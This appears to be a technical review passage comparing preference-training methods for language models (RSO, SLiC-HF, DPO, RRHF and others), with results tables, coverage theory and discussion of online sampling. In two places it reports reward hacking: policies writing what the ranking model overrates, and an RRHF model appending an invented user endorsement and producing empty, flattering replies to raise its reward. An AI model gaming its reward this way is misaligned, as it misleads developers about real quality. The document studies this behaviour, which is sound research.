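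### Results by loss and source of pairs

Liu and colleagues trained the same 770-million-parameter T5 policy with three losses and three sources of pairs, using an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. They then repeated the DPO runs with an 11-billion-parameter policy. The table gives each model's win rate against the SFT target text, as judged by PaLM 2-L, a general language model not used in training. For dialogue, the target is the preferred reply in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

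| Loss and policy | TL;DR, direct | TL;DR, base samples | TL;DR, RSO | Dialogue, direct | Dialogue, base samples | Dialogue, RSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge (SLiC), 770M | 60.54% | 67.34% | 69.26% | 15.69% | 30.66% | 32.56% |
| Hinge-norm, 770M | 66.63% | 68.46% | 70.84% | 22.89% | 35.96% | 38.58% |
| DPO, 770M | 67.72% | 69.02% | 71.86% | 24.01% | 39.56% | 40.98% |
| DPO, 11B | 85.03% | 85.66% | 86.01% | 52.80% | 66.79% | 70.26% |

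RSO scored highest in every row for both tasks. But on dialogue, most of the improvement came from replacing the dataset's pairs with the model's own samples. For the small policy, that change added 13 to 16 points, and RSO's filter added another 1.4 to 2.6. For the larger policy, the filter added 3.5 points on dialogue and only 0.35 on TL;DR, where the win rate was already about 86%.

The original SLiC hinge did worst with every source of pairs, and direct training hurt it most. Hinge-norm, which measures the gap relative to the reference model, scored 1.1 to 7.2 points higher than the original hinge and came close to DPO. This fits the earlier analysis of starting gaps.

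These runs left out SLiC's regularisation term. Liu and colleagues had tested weights from 0.5 to 500 on TL;DR, and the win rate stayed between 67.4% and 67.8%, compared with 67.3% without the term. But that test used pairs from the base policy, and the term could matter more in direct training, where SLiC-HF's summaries had kept getting longer.

The ranking model's own win rates were much higher than PaLM 2-L's. On dialogue, it gave the small DPO policy with RSO pairs 86.9%, while PaLM 2-L gave it 41.0%. On TL;DR, the ranking model put the plain hinge loss with RSO pairs first, at 93.4%, although PaLM 2-L put it below the other two losses. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to write what the ranking model overrates. A second, "gold" reward model also put the plain hinge first, but they had trained it on the same human comparisons, so it probably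 shared the ranking model's biases and was a poor check on them.

RSO also helped on a task with no preference data of its own. Liu and colleagues used the TL;DR policy and ranking model to make training pairs from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Compared with sampling from the base policy, RSO raised the win rate, as judged by PaLM 2-L, by 1.1 points with DPO, 1.6 with hinge-norm and 2.3 with the SLiC hinge. With the SLiC hinge, training on base-policy samples did slightly worse than direct training (33.2% against 33.6%).

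### What human raters preferred

Crowdworkers rated outputs from the three sources and chose the best, using much the same procedure as in the SLiC-HF test. The remaining share in each row had no preferred output.

| Task and loss | Direct | Base samples | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| TL;DR, hinge-norm | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| Dialogue, DPO | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| Dialogue, hinge-norm | 13% | 22% | 33% |

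RSO's lead was larger in human ratings than in PaLM 2-L's, especially on TL;DR, where people chose its summaries more than twice as often as those from direct training. The ratings also differed on which method came second on TL;DR, with people choosing direct training about twice as often as plain base-policy samples, while PaLM 2-L's ratings slightly favoured the base-policy samples.

Vote-splitting could explain part of this, since summaries from the model trained on base-policy samples may closely resemble the RSO summaries and lose votes to them. But direct training also scored higher on the quality ratings, which do not force a choice, at 3.84 against 3.74 with the DPO loss. The 47 raters did a median of 16 tasks each, which suggests that each of the four tests covered roughly a hundred prompts at most. A gap of 21% to 10% could be due to chance in a test that small, though the second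 loss gave almost the same split.

This result weakens the case for plain sample-and-rank on summaries. The model's own samples are not always better training data than a good set of human comparisons. On dialogue, however, human raters and PaLM 2-L both favored training on the model's own samples. None of the human evaluations included the original SLiC hinge loss.

### Does the gain come from the filter?

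RSO starts with eight times as many samples as SLiC-HF, so some of its lead might come from the larger pool. Liu and colleagues tested this on TL;DR with the DPO loss by comparing simple pairing, which uses each output once, with SLiC-HF's knockout tournament.

| Outputs used | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from base policy | simple | 4 | 68.51% |
| 8 from base policy | tournament | 7 | 68.57% |
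| 64 from base policy | simple | 32 | 68.84% |
| 64 from base policy | tournament | 63 | 71.08% |
| 8 kept by RSO | simple | 4 | 71.86% |
| 8 kept by RSO | tournament | 7 | 71.69% |

More samples alone made almost no difference, but plain sampling with a tournament over all 64 samples came within 0.8 points of RSO. The tournament's later rounds also shift training towards good outputs, without using the acceptance rule. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the first row's setting scored 69.02% in the main results and 68.51% here, although its ranking-model score was the same both times.

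RSO's practical advantage over the large tournament is that it needs four training pairs per prompt instead of 63. Scoring takes about as much compute, with 67 calls to the ranking model against 63, so filtering is a reasonable choice for a developer who has already sampled 64 outputs. SLiC-HF with eight samples needs only seven calls, but Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking for RSO took less than 10% of total training time.

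A theoretical result gives reason to doubt that both outputs in a pair should come from near the target policy. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) analyses how fast DPO converges when there are few possible outputs and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With uniformly sampled pairs, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If training also uses pairs in which one output is sampled with a bias towards high rewards and the other with a bias towards low rewards, the error shrinks much faster, roughly squaring at each step once it is small. The poor results that Xiao and colleagues got from pairs of above-average outputs add to this doubt. RSO with β = 0.5 can still keep some weaker outputs, which may be one reason it did better than keeping the top eight.

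### RAFT, ReST and the missing PPO baseline

Two simpler methods also select outputs by reward, but then fine-tune on them without any dispreferred outputs. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) uses the best sample for each prompt as the new SFT target. Reinforced self-training (ReST) rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and fine-tunes on every sample above a threshold, here 0.7. PaLM 2-L gave these win rates for the 770-million-parameter policy:

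| Method | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ReST | 34.36% | 15.58% |
| RAFT | 53.77% | 24.99% |
| RSO with DPO loss | 71.86% | 40.98% |

RSO leads RAFT by 16 to 18 points, far more than it leads plain sample-and-rank. Most of the gap with RAFT must come from training on contrasts between outputs, as in the SLiC-HF experiments. RAFT still slightly beat direct DPO on dialogue, which shows how poorly the dataset's own pairs suited this policy. Liu and colleagues ran only one round of each method. RAFT and ReST can both repeat the cycle with samples from the improved model, so the table probably understates what they can do, though RSO could repeat it too.

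None of these comparisons includes PPO. Liu and colleagues explain that they lacked expertise in RLHF and that earlier work had found DPO competitive with it. They left out RRHF because its loss resembles SLiC's and a fair comparison would have needed responses from other language models. RSO's results therefore show how to improve offline training, but not whether it matches reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because PPO beat DPO in later dialogue experiments.

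### RSO in other experiments

*Ada-RS* (2026) adapts the filter to teach a model when to reason before answering. The method samples equal numbers of answers with and without written reasoning, accepts pairs according to their rewards, and trains with DPO plus a likelihood term like the one in SLiC-HF.

Pool size remains a practical limit. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tried RSO on Anthropic's dialogue data, keeping four of eight samples per prompt, and found that its own method generally did better. This is a weak test of RSO because keeping half of a small pool can hardly change the distribution.

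Xiong and colleagues ran a fuller test with a 3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the original pairs and scored the results in place of human raters. GPT-4 also compared the replies with DPO's on 100 prompts.

| Method | Reward | Wins, losses, ties against DPO | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | – | 241 |
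| RSO | 2.25 | 36, 30, 34 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 37, 24, 39 | 240 |

RSO had a small advantage over DPO, and RSO's replies were 14% longer. DPO had better-suited training pairs here than in Liu and colleagues' work, because the pairs came from a fine-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter model. This makes the comparison more like one between RSO and plain sample-and-rank, where Liu and colleagues also found a small difference.

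Xiong and colleagues proposed multi-step RSO, which addresses the low acceptance rate by lowering β in stages. Each stage filters samples from the previous stage's distribution, which it has to shift only a little. Later stages therefore no longer depend on finding the target's preferred outputs among samples from the original base policy. In the example with one acceptance in 22,000, eleven equal stages would each accept about 40% of samples. Multi-step RSO raised the reward much more than ordinary RSO did, without making replies longer than DPO's.

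## What samples from a fixed base policy cannot teach

RSO selects more carefully among the base policy's outputs, but it cannot select an output that the base policy never generated. SLiC-HF has the same limit when all its samples come from the starting model. Developers can sample again as the model improves, or add outputs from other models or people. Both remedies often raise scores but have also made some models worse.

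### How often rare outputs turn up

Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance per sample of writing a certain kind of good summary. Eight sampled summaries of a post will include none of that kind 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and 64 will include none 53% of the time. When the samples include none, the pairs built from them don't either, so neither a filter nor a different loss can favour that kind of summary.

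The sampling settings can make the shortage worse. If the rare kind depends on choosing a token with a probability of 1% over one with a probability of 99%, SLiC-HF's temperature of 0.7 cuts the rarer token's probability to 0.14%, so there is a 91% chance that none of 64 samples would be of the rare kind.

A language model learns from all its prompts together. With eight samples for each of 117,000 posts, a type of summary with a 1% chance in each sample would still appear for about 9,000 posts, and training on pairs that include those summaries could make the type more common on the other posts. A type with a chance of one in ten million would probably not appear among the 940,000 samples. Moving from 8 to 64 candidates would add few outputs that rare, if any, which may be one more reason why it barely improved SLiC-HF.

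RRHF's results show how closely a trained model can follow its samples. Yuan and colleagues recorded the average reward of the training replies and the average reward of the *best* reply to each prompt, then compared both with the trained model's reward:

| Starting model | Training replies | Average reply | Average best reply | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | four of its own, two from dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
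| Alpaca, further fine-tuned | four of its own, two from dataset | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | four of its own, two from dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | four of its own | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Any of the three | two from dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |

In every row, the trained model's reward ends up within 0.08 of the average reward of the best replies. Yuan and colleagues therefore call RRHF a best-of-n learner, meaning that the model learns to write in one attempt about what a developer would get by sampling several replies and keeping the best. In the last row, the three starting models had rewards between −1.89 and −1.18 before training, yet all three finished at −1.31 when they trained on the same two replies.

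The match is an observed pattern that the loss does not enforce. RRHF's fine-tuning term, which imitates the best reply, probably helps keep the model near that level. On TL;DR, SLiC-HF's ranking loss beat imitation of the best of eight samples by about 20 points, so SLiC-HF may follow its samples less closely.

### Coverage and the price of a fixed sampler

Coverage is how much probability the sampling policy gives to the outputs the target policy favours. One simple measure is the largest ratio of an output's target probability to its sampling probability, and a larger ratio means worse coverage. In the earlier example with three outputs, the base policy gave the best one a probability of 0.10 and the target for β = 0.5 gave it 0.66, a ratio of 6.6. Sampling instead from a policy that had moved halfway, to the target for β = 1, would give that output a probability of 0.34 and lower the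 ratio to 1.9.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out what poor coverage costs. Their measure compares features of outputs, meaning numerical descriptions of them, instead of single outputs. If the base policy's summaries of a post hardly vary in tone, comparing them reveals little about which tone people prefer. With V for the covariance matrix of the features, C is the smallest number that satisfies

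V(target) ≤ C · V(sampler)

in every direction. The theorem takes the worst value of C over all samplers within a distance R of the target, where R also limits how far the target's parameters can lie from the base policy's. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of labelled pairs needed to get the parameters within ε of the target is:

| Source of pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Base policy only | at least C/ε² in the worst case |
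| Updated policy, round by round | about C ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger |

With C = 1,000 and R = 5, the first formula gives 100,000 pairs for an error of 0.1, and the second gives about 3,900. For an error of 0.01, they give 10 million and 250,000. Kim and colleagues also summarise their result as C ln(1/ε), but this omits the R²/ε² term, which dominates at high accuracy. The reduction in pairs then levels off at a factor of C/R², here 40, so fresh sampling saves many pairs only when initial coverage is poor.

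Fresh sampling helps because each round of training improves the data for the next. The first batch moves the policy towards the target, so the policy produces the target's favoured outputs more often. The next batch of the same size then contains more useful comparisons and leaves a smaller error.

However, the first batch still comes from the base policy, and the process cannot start unless that batch contains about C pairs. Fresh sampling makes better use of a rare output after it has appeared once, but it cannot start from an output that never appears.

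The lower bound holds for any learner that sees only labelled base-policy pairs, so it also covers the ranking-calibration loss. It describes a worst case with one prompt and a base policy picked to be as unhelpful as possible. The upper bound applies only to DPO and needs stronger assumptions:

- Each policy multiplies the base policy's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, and the target has this form too.
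- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.
- Batches are large, and each round finds the lowest possible loss.

Real language models change their features during training. The labels also usually come from a reward model, in which case the method would move towards the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. The upper bound would not apply to a hinge loss either, because it doesn't capture how strong a preference is.

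Kim and colleagues tested the idea on TL;DR with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries per post and a reward model picked the better one. The comparison run trained on the first round's pairs five times. Over five repetitions, the model with fresh samples kept improving, while the other soon levelled off and then got worse.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training, and three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised it to 41.3%. With fresh samples, it reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. These results agree with the theory but do not test its claim about the number of samples, because the runs with fresh samples also used three or five times as many labelled pairs, which may explain some of their advantage.

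### Sampling again during training

RRHF can also sample in rounds. Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca on its own replies and those in the dataset, sampled new replies from the trained model, and repeated the process. The reward rose from −1.02 to −0.96 and then to −0.94. When crowdworkers compared the first two versions on 100 prompts, they preferred the second-round model on 10 prompts, preferred the first-round model on none, and rated the other 90 as ties.

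By the third round, the trained model no longer matched the average reward of its best training replies, which was −0.65. Yuan and colleagues attributed the gap to cheating. The model had started to add an invented follow-up in which a user called the reply harmless and helpful, and the reward model scored this highly. They cut off the extra text when testing the model but left it in the training replies, so some of the reported improvement in those replies came from the invented text.

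Sampling every 32 training steps made the problem much worse. The reward jumped to 0.34, but the replies became friendly and empty, thanking the user and offering more help without answering anything. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, rose from 14.8 to 63.8. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the reward to −0.86 and perplexity to 19.8, close to the 21.5 of the dataset's preferred replies.

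That −0.86 is better than the −1.03 that both PPO and ordinary RRHF scored. But online RRHF gives up most of the simplicity that makes a ranking loss attractive. It needs a reference model again, a penalty to tune and about 30 hours of training. Ordinary RRHF took four to six hours to sample and another four to six to train on the same kind of hardware.

Two studies from 2024 examined why online training does better. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss, IPO, and changed only where the outputs came from. The offline policies trained on existing pairs, while the online policies trained on their own fresh outputs. A preference model trained on the same existing pairs labelled those fresh outputs, so neither group had more human judgements.

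Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training on all four datasets, which included TL;DR and both parts of Anthropic's dialogue data. Its best results were also higher, even though they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

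They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. If the online run had done better because its data contained better or more varied outputs, the new policy should have matched it. Instead, the new policy did barely better than ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. When they kept the original order, offline training reproduced the online run exactly, as it must. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

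Coverage alone does not easily explain this result. In the linear setting of Kim and colleagues, a learner could fit all the saved pairs at once, and their order would hardly matter. The result suggests that a neural network also benefits from training on outputs when it is likely to generate them. Early in a shuffled run, many pairs contain outputs that only a much later policy would generate.

Better outputs did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model offline on pairs in which both responses came from a finished online policy. That policy wrote far better text than the SFT model, but the SFT model improved only slightly. Sampling the pairs from a policy close to the one about to be trained did help. This supports sample-and-rank over direct training, since SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank pairs come from the policy about to be trained.

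Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how often the starting model produced the best outputs. When the reward favoured the shortest possible replies, which the starting model seldom wrote, PPO improved faster by sampling small batches often than by training on large batches that grew out of date. When the reward favoured replies of average length, the sampling schedule made little difference. A fixed set of samples may be enough where the preferred outputs are already common.

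Human preferences often resemble the first case, at least in length, because preference training on TL;DR made summaries much longer than the SFT model's usual output.

But sampling at every step seems unnecessary. In Tajwar and colleagues' short-reply test, PPO did about as well with eight training steps per batch as with one. Lanchantin and colleagues also got most of the benefit on AlpacaEval 2 when they updated the sampling policy every ten steps in their DPO runs. A developer might therefore get much of the gain by pausing a SLiC-HF run a few times to make new pairs, though this evidence comes from other losses.

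### Outputs from other models and people

Outputs from other sources can include responses that the base policy rarely generates. In the theory of Kim and colleagues, when the pairs come from another model, that model's coverage replaces the base policy's. A collection of replies from many sources could therefore be a better starting point than samples from a weak model.

The RRHF table gives a small example. The dataset's two replies were worse on average than Alpaca's own, so adding them lowered the training set's average reward from −1.21 to −1.30. But one of them was sometimes the best reply to a prompt, so the average best reward rose from −1.02 to −0.95. The trained model's reward rose from −1.08 to −1.02, a gain only slightly larger than the spread between repeated runs.

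Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a model called Wombat on replies from LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model, with ChatGPT as the judge. Ranking improved somewhat on plain imitation. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored a total of 612, against 574 for a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies. But in a separate comparison, Wombat scored 548 against 669 for ChatGPT, which had supplied some of its best training examples.

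A 2025 study asked directly when a model should train on its own outputs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds, using either the model's own replies or replies from other models in a public dataset. The same ranking model labelled all the pairs. They ran the experiment with DPO and with a SLiC-HF loss, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (in per cent):

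| Training replies | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, SLiC-HF | Zephyr 7B, DPO | Zephyr 7B, SLiC-HF | Phi-2 2.7B, DPO | Phi-2 2.7B, SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 24.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 28.9 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 25.3 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
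| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 32.6 | 22.2 | 19.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 39.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Llama, already a finished chat model, did best when trained on its own replies in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only gone through SFT, did best with outside replies in the first round and its own in the second. Olmo 3 uses the same order, with outside pairs for DPO before reinforcement learning. Phi-2 scored slightly higher with outside replies in both rounds, but its scores changed so little that they are weak evidence.

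Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A model that rarely writes good replies first needs varied examples of what people prefer. Once it can write good replies, it learns more from comparing its own best and worst attempts. To find out which stage a model is in, they have a ranking model compare its replies with the outside ones, and they recommend training on whichever set wins more often. Before training, Llama's own replies won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which fits the first-round results for both losses.

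The rule failed for Zephyr after a round on its own replies. Zephyr's replies then won 58% of comparisons, but outside replies improved the DPO model more. Sun and colleagues suggest that the outside replies were better after correcting for length. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but it implies that the test can be wrong when the ranking model favours long replies.

The quality of the outside replies does not fully explain the gains. In another test, Zephyr trained with DPO on replies from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better but less varied than those in the public dataset. Starting from SFT, Zephyr reached 13.5% with Llama's replies, about the same as with its own, and 20.8% with the public dataset. After a first round on the public dataset, a second round on Llama's replies brought it to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on the public dataset. The first result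 agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs from a single strong policy did little for an SFT model.

The table also shows that Llama's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained with SLiC-HF first on outside replies and then on its own. DPO reached 40.6% with the same sequence. Sun and colleagues suspect that a difference between the losses explains the gap, but they did not identify it. A developer who changes the source of the pairs during a SLiC-HF run should check the model's outputs soon afterwards.

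### When fresh samples lose a good output

The one advantage of a fixed base policy as a sampler is that it can still write at the end of training whatever it could write at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a policy that trains on its own changing samples can nearly stop writing the best output even while its average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse.

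They measure coverage as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the policy's probability of writing one of the highest-reward outputs. If p is 1% for every prompt, coverage is 100, the average number of samples needed to see such an output.

A small example shows how the best output can lose ground. A policy has three kinds of output for a prompt:

- Output A has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17.
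- Output B has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.50.
- A large number of other outputs have a reward of 0 and share the remaining 0.33.

The average reward is 0.62. In REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, each output's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. For A this is 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065, and for B it is 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14. Both scores rise, but probabilities must add up to 1, and B's score rises enough that A's probability falls slightly, even though A has the higher reward.

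In the case that Huang and colleagues construct, this decline continues until the best output is exponentially rare. The policy then almost never samples that output, so training has hardly any signal to raise its probability again, and progress can stall for an exponentially large number of steps. The base policy in that case had a coverage of at most 6. Even with a probability of only 1/6, the best output would appear among 16 samples from the base policy about 95% of the time.

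A KL penalty towards the base policy doesn't prevent this. To let the policy reach a high reward, the penalty has to be weak, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the best output has become very rare. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy. Each round then makes a small, safe improvement. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is

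P_t(y|x) ∝ P_base(y|x) · exp(t·r(x,y)/β)

and the best outputs never become less likely. If the rounds are only approximately right, but close enough, each policy still writes a best output at least half as often as the base policy did, for most prompts.

Kim and colleagues derive nearly the same formula but consider it a flaw, because as t grows, all the probability moves to the highest-reward output, while RLHF's target keeps a fixed balance between reward and closeness to the base policy. They tested REBEL, which also updates its reference model every round, on the chat task described above. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five.

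The two papers have different goals. Resetting the reference suits a task such as mathematics, where a checker makes the reward reliable and a developer wants to maximise it. With a learned reward for summaries or dialogue, repeated resets remove the constraint that limits over-optimisation.

Coverage collapse has so far been proved only for REINFORCE, in a constructed case with one prompt. The proof does not show that online DPO collapses this way, or how often PPO does on real tasks. The PPO and GRPO runs that beat offline training on chat show that fresh samples often help anyway.

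Huang and colleagues note that best-of-n and SFT on filtered base-policy samples already have guarantees that depend on the base policy's coverage, which is a reason to keep those samples. A developer who trains in rounds could mix some of them into each new set of pairs, which would keep good early outputs in the data with little extra work. Whether this helps a ranking-calibration loss is untested.

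### Can post-training add what the base policy lacks?

In 2026, researchers were still debating whether post-training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the answer depends on whether the training outputs go beyond the model's accessible support, the set of outputs it could already reach with a realistic number of samples. In their view, the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning does not determine the answer.

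A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so "could write" has to mean "could write in practice". This is easy to misjudge after RLHF. Under the formula for RLHF's target with β at 0.5, a reward advantage of 2 over the alternatives multiplies an output's odds by e⁴, or about 55. An output that starts with a probability of 1% rises to 36%, which looks like a new ability to anyone who tests the model once per prompt. One that starts at one in a million rises only to about one in 18,000.

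Li and Liu distinguish behaviours in the tail of the model's distribution, which repeated sampling can find, from those behind a barrier, which need several unlikely steps in a row. If a solution needs five steps that each have a 1% chance, ordinary sampling finds it about once in ten billion attempts. Sample-and-rank can reweight the tail, but it will almost never find such a solution to put in a pair. Li and Liu offer a way to classify claims rather than an experiment, and the boundary between tail and barrier depends on the sampling budget.

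Zhao and colleagues make a similar but more detailed distinction in their survey. A model may fail because it rarely writes the opening that leads to a good answer, or because it writes that opening and then continues badly. Fresh samples help with the second problem because they contain the model's own mistakes in the contexts where they occur. The first problem may need outside help, but perhaps only a little.

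Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, gave the model such help in small amounts. The model writes its answer to a maths or programming problem in chunks, and a judge model reviews each one. If the judge finds an error, it cuts the text at the first wrong step, writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and lets the first model continue. Each answer gets up to four reviews. Training then rewards correct final answers rather than simply imitating the corrections. In the five-step example, corrections at four steps would leave the model with one unlikely step to find, so it would succeed about once in 100 attempts.

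This method beat the strongest competing method by up to 9.4 percentage points on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The competitors included GRPO alone and GRPO after SFT on the judge's complete answers. A moderate number of corrections worked best. With too many, the answers became too different from what the model was likely to write, and it learned less from them.

Chen and colleagues took this approach because earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples often struggles to find solutions beyond the base model's practical reach. Their results show that outside corrections can help, but a higher average score alone doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, since it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Applying Li and Liu's distinction would also require having the original model attempt the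 newly solved problems many times to see whether it ever succeeds.

The method also needs answers that a program can check. For summaries or dialogue, a preference-based version could have a stronger model repair a few base-policy outputs before the ranking model compares them. SLiC-HF's regularisation term can already bring in outside text when it trains on a human reference, but on TL;DR those references came from the SFT data and contained little new to the model.
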